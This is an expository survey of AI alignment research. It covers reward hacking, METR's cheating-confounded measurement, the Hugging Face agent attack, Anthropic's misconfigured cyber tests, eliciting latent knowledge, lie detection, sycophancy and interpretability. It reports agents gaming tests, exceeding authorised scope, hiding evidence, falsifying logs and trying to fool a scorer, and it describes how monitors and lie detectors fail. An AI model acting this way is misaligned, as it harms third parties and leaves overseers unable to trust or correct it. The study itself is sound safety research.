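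Some of what researchers count as cheating is less clear. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of coding problems. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. But employers often want programmers to look up published fixes, so unless the instructions rule this out, the problem is at least partly an unclear request.

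If misread requests caused most reward hacking, models should do less of it as they get better at understanding requests. The results are mixed. Cursor and the ImpossibleBench benchmark generally found more reward hacking in more capable models, but each found an exception, OpenAI's GPT models in one case and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking in more capable models. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, which suggests that failing to find an honest solution matters more than failing to understand the task.

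How a model represents its developers' wishes may also affect what it learns from cheating. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this behavior more than some other remedies did. Perhaps a model that has permission to cheat still learns to follow instructions, instead of learning to ignore them as it would without permission. But Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands very well why it works.

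### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to prevent METR (2026) from reliably estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

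METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In some tasks, for example, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

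| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70%, and its time horizon is probably above 20 hours. Excluding the tasks where it cheated leaves three successes in six attempts, so the estimate is based on less data.

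METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it measures how well the model does what the task's designer wanted. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets a passing score. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Misreading is an unlikely explanation for the attempts to access hidden tests, because the reason for hiding a test is obvious. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR include attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A system usually has to represent what people would object to in order to conceal it from them. So in at least some of these cases, the model seems to have represented what people intended and acted against it.

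However, METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, so unclear requests may account for some cases. Its post doesn't give the wording and the model's reasoning for each attempt, so readers can't classify the attempts individually. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

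In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

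The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, where each had to obtain a secret piece of data by using one particular weakness in a program. The instructions clearly said to use only that weakness and that any other approach would fail. But the test's authors estimated that about 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

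They quickly found another way to get the secret data. They didn't just submit it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents understood the restriction and discussed it at length, and some said explicitly that it ruled out the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face or otherwise cheating was an intended part of the task, though they ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time.

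The case is especially informative because the agents were largely right about what the user permitted but wrong about what the scorer would check, and they acted on their belief about the scorer. An agent that cared only about the user's instructions would have had no reason to fool the scorer, and would have reported that the task was impossible.

Agents that joined the exchange received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may therefore have been unsure whose instructions to follow. This might explain why an agent joined a project already under way, but not why agents that had acknowledged the user's limits started one.

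A few agents did act on their doubts. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but avoided a step that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues say that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did, but in these cases a judgment about what was acceptable seems to have changed an agent's behaviour.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

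The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret data. Claude actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

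So Claude may have understood the request and been wrong about its situation. If a shopkeeper asks an assistant to throw away the empty boxes and wrongly tells him that a box containing a customer's order is empty, he can follow her wishes as he understands them and still do damage. Of the three causes, an unclear request fits best, although the prompt here was false as well as incomplete.

That explanation becomes weaker once a model has evidence that its target is real. The three models responded differently:

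- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would be a misreading.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that this was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, and went ahead. Its software ran on 15 real systems.
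- An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic's explanation of the Opus 4.7 runs is not entirely consistent. In describing the incident, Anthropic reports the excuse about the exercise for two of the four runs, but in its later analysis it says that models which recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the other two runs contained the same reasoning. If they didn't, they would be better candidates for cases where a model acted against an intent it had represented.

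Mythos 5 is hard to classify for a different reason. It clearly represented what its developers would want if the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that the internet was not real. This may have been an honest mistake, or its task may have biased its judgment. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same clues about its surroundings when no task depends on the answer. If it then usually concluded that the internet was real, the task had probably biased its original judgment.

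Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false prompt does support it. That explanation doesn't fit a later case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

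### Inferring motives from incidents

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents ignore what people want. Wijk and colleagues studied agents that had found the message exchange, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Nobody publishes investigations of agents that report that their task is impossible. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 don't give a rate either, because many of the other runs may never have given the agent a chance to attack a real system.

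A study by Transluce, a research organisation, comes closer to ordinary use by examining real coding sessions for signs that a model had exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero reports that the study found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts severe. But a model that says its code works when it doesn't may simply be mistaken.

Transcripts are also imperfect evidence of motives. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labels could overlap:

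| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Some of the original agents had also experimented with falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the altered entries that the investigators found were obvious small-scale tests.

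Even an accurate transcript may leave out what caused a decision. Written reasoning is probably more reliable about complicated plans than about simple choices. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always showed the model using it. An attack that lasts days takes a lot of planning, so the transcripts are fairly good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. They are weaker evidence of why the agents didn't stop, because continuing takes no planning.

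What a model says after cheating is even weaker evidence about whether it considered the user's wishes at the time. It could disown its conduct either way, because it has learned from human text what people say about cheating, and human raters probably prefer answers that condemn it. A better test would be to steer the model's activations along a direction that represents "the user would not want this" and see whether it cheats less.

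Good behaviour in tests can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But according to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra is also remarkably good at noticing when someone is testing it, and it can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

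### Knowing and caring

The idea that an AI system might know what people want and do something else is much older than these incidents. Rob Bensinger defended it in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, as part of a view associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and also published Rogero's survey. Critics of that view had argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant, so it would not do something terrible because of a badly worded instruction.

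Bensinger accepted that such a machine would know. His argument was roughly this:

1. A system's goals determine what it does with its knowledge.
2. Its programmers have to give it goals before it is clever enough to work out what they really meant.
3. When it later works this out, it will change its behaviour only if its existing goals tell it to do what they meant.

A swindler can understand exactly what a customer wants and use that knowledge to cheat him. Likewise, a system with the wrong goal could use an accurate model of its makers to predict what they will do. Bensinger claimed that intelligence alone won't make a system care about what people mean and that someone has to build this in, though he did not claim that a system could never come to care.

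In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that language models should nevertheless change people's minds about part of the problem. He said MIRI's writers had seen a major difficulty in specifying human values, which means obtaining a function that rates how good an outcome is by human standards. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, because it could judge everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and people could read and use its judgments.

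In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, a man has a device that grants wishes literally. He wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might be badly injured, and no short list of conditions covers everything he cares about. GPT-4 can say immediately that the explosion is not what he wanted.

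The two sides disagree about what the earlier writers had predicted. Barnett said they had expected it to be hard to get a usable specification of human values, and that this had turned out to be easier than they suggested. He did not say they had predicted that AI would fail to understand those values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others replied that they had always expected a capable system to know what people value. They said the hard part was making the system pursue it, and that GPT-4's answers show only that it knows. Yudkowsky also said that his story was about how much information a wish contains, not a prediction that an AI would misunderstand one.

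Bensinger's essay gives some support to both sides. Bensinger states plainly that the machine will know what people mean, as the replies claim. But the second step of the argument is that programmers must set the goals before the machine understands them, and language models reverse that order. They learn a great deal about what people mean from text before developers train them to act as assistants. Developers can use that understanding in the training, for example by having a model judge whether an answer is what the user wanted. The 2013 argument did not allow for this advantage.

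The Hugging Face agents are a good example of what Bensinger described, at least regarding the limits of their task. Their behavior is consistent with Barnett's view, since he never claimed that understanding was enough. It also doesn't show that training cannot make a system act on what it understands. Anthropic's research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though that was a single run.

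The incident does bear on how useful Barnett's function would be. An ordinary person's judgment of outcomes is a good guide when nobody is trying to deceive them. The agents expected a model to judge from their transcripts whether they had done what the task required, and they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. So a model that judges human wishes well in conversation would also have to do so when the system it is evaluating controls part of what it sees.

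## The risk that a model reports what people would believe instead of what it knows

A system that controls what people see can mislead them about what it has done. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident experimented with falsifying the record of their actions, and a system that runs a building could falsify its camera footage. People would then need the system to tell them what the footage leaves out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report such facts. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

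### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and machinery, and its owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the start of the video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

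Some of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. One might let a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and then take the real diamond. The predicted video would still show a diamond in place. But to predict that video, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow, and the owner would reject the plan if she knew about the screen.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers can train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. They chose a plain question so that if the diamond is gone and the reporter answers "Yes", the answer is clearly false.

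### Two reporters

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which affect which and probabilities for their values. Real neural networks are more complicated, but a training method that always works should also work in this simple case.

Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". A thief has put up the screen without anyone noticing and taken the diamond.

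A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the owner's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond at a point inside the thief's bag, sets the owner's variable to "in a thief's bag" and answers "No."

A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what the owner would conclude from them. Because the video shows a diamond on its stand and she doesn't understand the actions, she would believe the diamond is still there. The human simulator sets her variable for the diamond's location to "in the vault" and answers "Yes."

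The table shows how the two reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is in the vault.

| What happens | What the video shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief is slow to put up the screen, then takes the diamond | The screen going up, then a diamond | No | No | No |
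| A thief puts up the screen unnoticed, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only when nobody watching the video could tell that a theft took place. If developers keep such cases out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score, and it isn't clear which one training would produce.

If some of these cases slip in, the human simulator will match the labels better than the direct translator does. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and miss the theft in ten of them. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it makes the same ten mistakes. With 100,000 labels of the same quality, the direct translator would fail to match 1,000, so more labels would not help. Labellers who occasionally press the wrong button do less harm than labellers who can't see or understand what happened, because neither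 reporter can predict accidental slips.

### How understanding people makes the human simulator possible

A human simulator needs the abilities that false-belief and perspective-taking tests measure, because it has to work out what someone can see through the camera and what they will believe as a result. In the story of Sally and her marble, a human simulator trained on Sally's answers would have to predict her mistake to report, as she would, that the marble is in the basket. A direct translator would report that it is in the box.

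Better understanding of people therefore doesn't by itself make a model's reports honest. A direct translator also has to understand what the owner means by "diamond" and "in the vault", so a system that understands people very well could report either what it knows or what people would believe. Capability and honesty also seem to be separate in current models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

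### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test a training method by trying to imagine a case where it would still produce a bad reporter. They reject the method if they find even one such counterexample, because they want one that works however capable AI systems become. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, not that it usually would.

Training on labels from someone who knows what happened may not remove this risk. For example, one person could run the vault and try to fool the others, then label the videos herself. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But the reporter could learn to imitate a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then match all the labels and still miss a trick that no person understands.

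Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, from everything else. The penalty would therefore be larger for a human simulator, which needs the finished video, than for a direct translator, which can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond.

In the counterexample, a thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer "Yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. This reporter can answer earlier than a direct translator, so the penalty favours it, but its answer is wrong whenever the thief takes the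 diamond.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring that small changes in the world lead to small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose the thief puts up the screen in one second, then halves the time on each later attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and a direct translator gives the same answer to both. A human simulator answers "No" nine times and then "Yes", and developers could penalise that jump.

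The penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is how much the predictor's variables have changed. This fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the sentence but makes it describe a very different world. A direct translator would rightly change its answer and would be penalized for doing so.

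In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### When a model's concepts differ from people's

A direct translator also needs the model to have concepts that correspond to a person's, and it may not. The set of concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world is called an ontology. The Alignment Research Center's short summary of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

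In the vault example the mapping was easy, because the predictor had a variable for what was at each point and one possible value was "diamond". If the predictor represented only atoms, the translator would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, which count as a vault, and when a diamond is inside a vault. The rule would be even longer if the predictor represented something more basic than atoms.

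Another remedy that Christiano and colleagues considered, penalising complicated reporters, fails when the direct translator is more complicated than the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size is fixed because it needs only the video and the owner's way of reasoning. The translation may grow with the predictor until it is the larger of the two.

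Christiano and colleagues think a model is unlikely in practice to differ from people in a neat way, such as by representing atoms where people think of objects. They worry more about messy differences, where the model's variables match no concept that a person would recognise. They pointed out in 2021 that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not make sense of many others. The models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet found in them, or they might do some of their computation in ways that have no short explanation.

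### Whether capable learners share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the more hopeful view, holds that capable learners converge on similar concepts because the world makes some ways of dividing it up more useful than others. If so, a good predictor of vault videos probably has something close to a variable for the diamond. The similarity between text models and vision models is some evidence for the hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) also cites as evidence that people manage to understand one another's words, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

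Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, under certain conditions, a translation must exist between two learners' models of the same environment. Each model has its own internal variables, and the conditions guarantee that one learner's variable is a function of the other's. In outline, separate parts of the environment must each be enough to work out the variable, and the variable must account for everything those parts have in common. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

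For example, two people who each see a different 10,000 flips of a bent coin can both closely estimate its bias, meaning how often it lands heads. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one set of flips from the other. So if a learner's model explains why the two sets resemble each other, it must contain, in some form, enough information to work out the bias.

A diamond may be a bit like this, since photographs from two sides of the vault would each reveal it. But the theorem applies only to concepts that meet its conditions, and it doesn't show which of the concepts people care about meet them.

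There is also a difficulty in finding the right translation when one exists, because many mappings can make the trainer's answers come out true. Suppose the predictor's state consists of N possible combinations of values and people label k of them. A mapping can give either answer for each combination that nobody has labelled, so the number of mappings that fit every label is

2^(N − k)

Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. If people label 1,000 of them, more than a million remain, and each of those doubles the number of mappings that fit the labels. So a reporter can fit all the labels without finding the variable that the predictor uses for the diamond. A related general result in logic is that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation.

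Nearly all of these mappings are very complicated, and training tends to find simple ones. A defender of natural abstraction can therefore argue that if the predictor has a single compact variable for the diamond, the simplest mapping will use it. This argument works well against the complicated mappings but much less well against the human simulator, because a predictor that understands people may also have a compact variable for what the owner will believe. That concept is as natural as a diamond, and it fits the labels better because it also matches the mistaken ones. Even if people and the model shared every concept, training could still produce a model that reports what the owner thinks is in the vault instead of what is there.

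One way to separate the two would be to train the reporter on answers from experts who have examined the predictor's variables as well as the video. This requires experts who can interpret the variables, and their mistakes would again end up in the labels.

### Recovering what a model knows

Researchers test these ideas by training models to give false answers to questions with known answers, then trying to recover the true ones. They can't easily use questions that no person can answer, because they couldn't check the results.

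In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47. With Bob's name in the prompt, such a model is a simple human simulator, because it reports what a mistaken person would say.

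The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On average, probes trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of that gap, which works out to about 0.79, so the models still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's answers. Methods that used no labels did much worse, closing at most 36% of the gap when trained on all the questions. When training the models, the researchers had changed them as little as possible, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to find.

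A model can give a false answer without lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to represent the sky as green, or it might simply learn to produce the sentence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

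Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models that use a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some follow a design from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One of these models treats the user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée", but when the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information. Cooney and colleagues then compared lie detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie and on the 13 trained models. The scores are medians, and guessing gives 0.5.

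| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

When the researchers used a prompt to produce the lie about gender, the probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" still scored 0.85, so training seems to have made that lie harder to detect. The other two detectors did badly on the lie whether it was prompted or trained, so they may not work on this kind of lie. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this is partly because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

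Training the detectors further has not solved the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise other models' lies. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted.

Some models that give false answers were not built for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport certain political topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such topics. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, and when asked to classify their own answers as true or false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. Training on honest answers about unrelated subjects also made them more truthful, though none of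 the techniques tested removed all the false answers. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) likewise got some of its best results from general training against deception.

All these researchers could check their results, which the owner of the vault can't do. Two kinds of method are meant for situations like hers. In one, developers train a model on easy questions, as they might train the reporter, and hope that it stays truthful on hard ones. The other uses no human labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that training without labels could match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks.

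Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test questions make both kinds of method look better than they are. In those questions, no feature stands out more to the model than whether a statement is true. They wrote harder sets of questions, including some where another feature stands out more than truth, and no method did reliably well. For a model trained on human writing, what a person would say could easily be such a feature.

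### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. Like the human simulator, it can result from training on human judgments. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) notes that people sometimes prefer an untrue answer. A model trained on their ratings learns to give that answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a simple rule that fits a systematic error in the feedback. This also describes a model that copies the labels of people who have missed a theft.

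A sycophantic model follows what the user says or hopes, while a human simulator follows what a person would conclude from the evidence. Suppose the diamond is safe and visible in the video, but its anxious owner says, "I'm sure someone has stolen it." A sycophantic model agrees with her, but a direct translator and a human simulator that imitates a typical viewer both tell her that the diamond is there.

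Sycophancy is easier to detect than human simulation. Researchers can keep the facts the same, change the user's stated opinion, and see whether the answer changes. This test would not detect a human simulator, which would report that a stolen diamond was safe whatever the owner said about it.

Harris and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without correcting the feedback. They gave a small Qwen model one-digit additions with a user's answer and asked it whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on how suggestible an imaginary evaluator was. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, they told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a condition it had never seen in training.

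Compared with ordinary training on the same rewards, training with the descriptions lowered the model's rate of false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Descriptions that didn't match the rewards made no difference, so the model had apparently learned how the evaluator's weakness affected the reward. But the method was unreliable, and the model stayed sycophantic in three of the nine training runs.

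Developers might similarly describe the evaluator of each of the vault's training videos as more or less easy to fool, then ask the reporter to answer for an evaluator who could never be fooled. The reporter might respond by imitating a more careful viewer of the same video. Harris and colleagues could check that the answers to their sums had become more accurate, but the vault's owner would have no way to tell whether this had happened.

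## Explaining models to people in terms they can use

A truthful reporter is of little use to the vault's owner if she can't follow its answers. Which answers she can follow depends on what she already knows, and the same is true of anyone who wants to understand an AI system.

When researchers asked Gemma, a small Google model, to pick a whole number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7. You might tell someone who has never used a language model that it has favourite numbers, and that asking it a hundred times probably won't turn up most of the others. That explanation would leave an engineer wondering whether the cause was the model's probabilities or the way the program samples from them. You might instead tell the engineer that the model gives most of its probability to the tokens "5" and "7", so drawing more samples barely helps, but the beginner doesn't know what a token is. Both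 explanations are true, and which is better depends on the listener.

### A model that explains itself

Interpretability is research into how AI systems work. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help with this research by adapting their explanations to the listener. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. It builds a mental model of the user, including what the user knows and is confused about, and the user gradually builds a better one of it.

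The model also offers help that nobody asked for. If a beginner asks why Gemma keeps choosing 7, the model might add that asking again won't help, and check whether the beginner had assumed the choice was random.

To show why a user model is necessary, Kim and colleagues imagine a system that tries hard to explain things but knows nothing about the user. It has to either guess what the user needs or explain everything. This may work for a simple idea, but someone who wants to learn just enough string theory for casual conversation would have to keep reminding the system of that.

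This is a good argument for remembering what users say, but a weaker one for working out what they haven't said, such as a misconception they don't know they have. Kim and colleagues count both as mental models, and their comparison with teaching supports the second, more demanding kind. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. To choose such a task, a teacher has to know what the learner can already do, which the learner can't always say.

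Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study the network's internals directly, using methods such as probes and steering. Inspection usually produces a result that other people can examine, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced an answer. But two people who talk to a model have different conversations, so they have no shared result to check. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end of each conversation, like the minutes of a meeting. That would help people compare notes, but they would still be relying on the model's account of itself.

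They concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, since it can miss any behaviour that neither side brings up. It also relies on a cooperative model. They therefore think inspection may be better for high-stakes work, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also warn that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in unwanted ways, as it did for the traveller to Hawaii in the dashboard experiment.

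For models that may be deceptive, they suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would talk to a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A lying model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. But this helps only if researchers can interpret what they see, and current lie detectors do poorly on lies that models have been trained to tell.

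Even an honest model may explain itself poorly. Kim and colleagues point out that models often don't know why they do well or badly, just as native speakers can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

The approach is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method. Each user gets a different explanation, so experiments are difficult to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether users can predict the model's behaviour afterwards. For example, a user could talk to a model about which requests it refuses and then predict its response to 20 new requests. If the user gets 12 right before the conversation and 17 after it, the conversation probably helped. Comparing these results with those of a second group that read a fixed explanation would show whether the conversation helped more. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place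 of people during development, since human studies are expensive.

All of this is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. Some other studies are relevant to parts of it, including whether models check that they and their users understand each other.

### Common ground and clarification

People in conversation constantly check whether they understand one another by asking questions, saying "right" and correcting misunderstandings. Herbert Clark and other researchers call this grounding. Its goal is common ground, meaning enough shared understanding for the purpose at hand. Grounding in this sense is unrelated to connecting words to things in the world.

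*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research that found language models produce far fewer grounding acts than people and tend to proceed as if common ground already existed. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) similarly cites work by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models struggled with grounding.

The second paper studies how people talk while playing Portal 2, a puzzle game for two players. Automatic labelling found 532 requests for clarification in the recordings. Even a simple request could take several turns to settle. Players also learned from their partner's gaze, movement and handling of objects. A chatbot usually has only the user's typed words, so it has more reason than a human player to ask questions.

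*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to examine whether a model asks questions at the right time, which counting its questions can't show. A person and GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle together, one as the helper and the other as the worker, and each may have knowledge or abilities that the other lacks. Pairs of people clarify and repair misunderstandings more when they can't see the same thing, and the paper predicts that pairs of a person and a model will do the same. A model that asked equally often in both conditions would be asking out of habit rather than in response to what its partner could see.

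More questions are not always better for the user either. *Is That Clear?* points out that answering a model's questions may make people feel that it has understood them, so they check its answer less carefully. For example, a model helping with a tax return might sensibly ask which year it is for and whether the user is married, but still apply the wrong tax rate. Researchers could measure this risk by planting errors in a model's answers and comparing how many errors users catch when the model asks questions first and when it doesn't.

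### New words for machine concepts

A model and a user can't easily establish common ground about something neither has a word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that we should therefore invent words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

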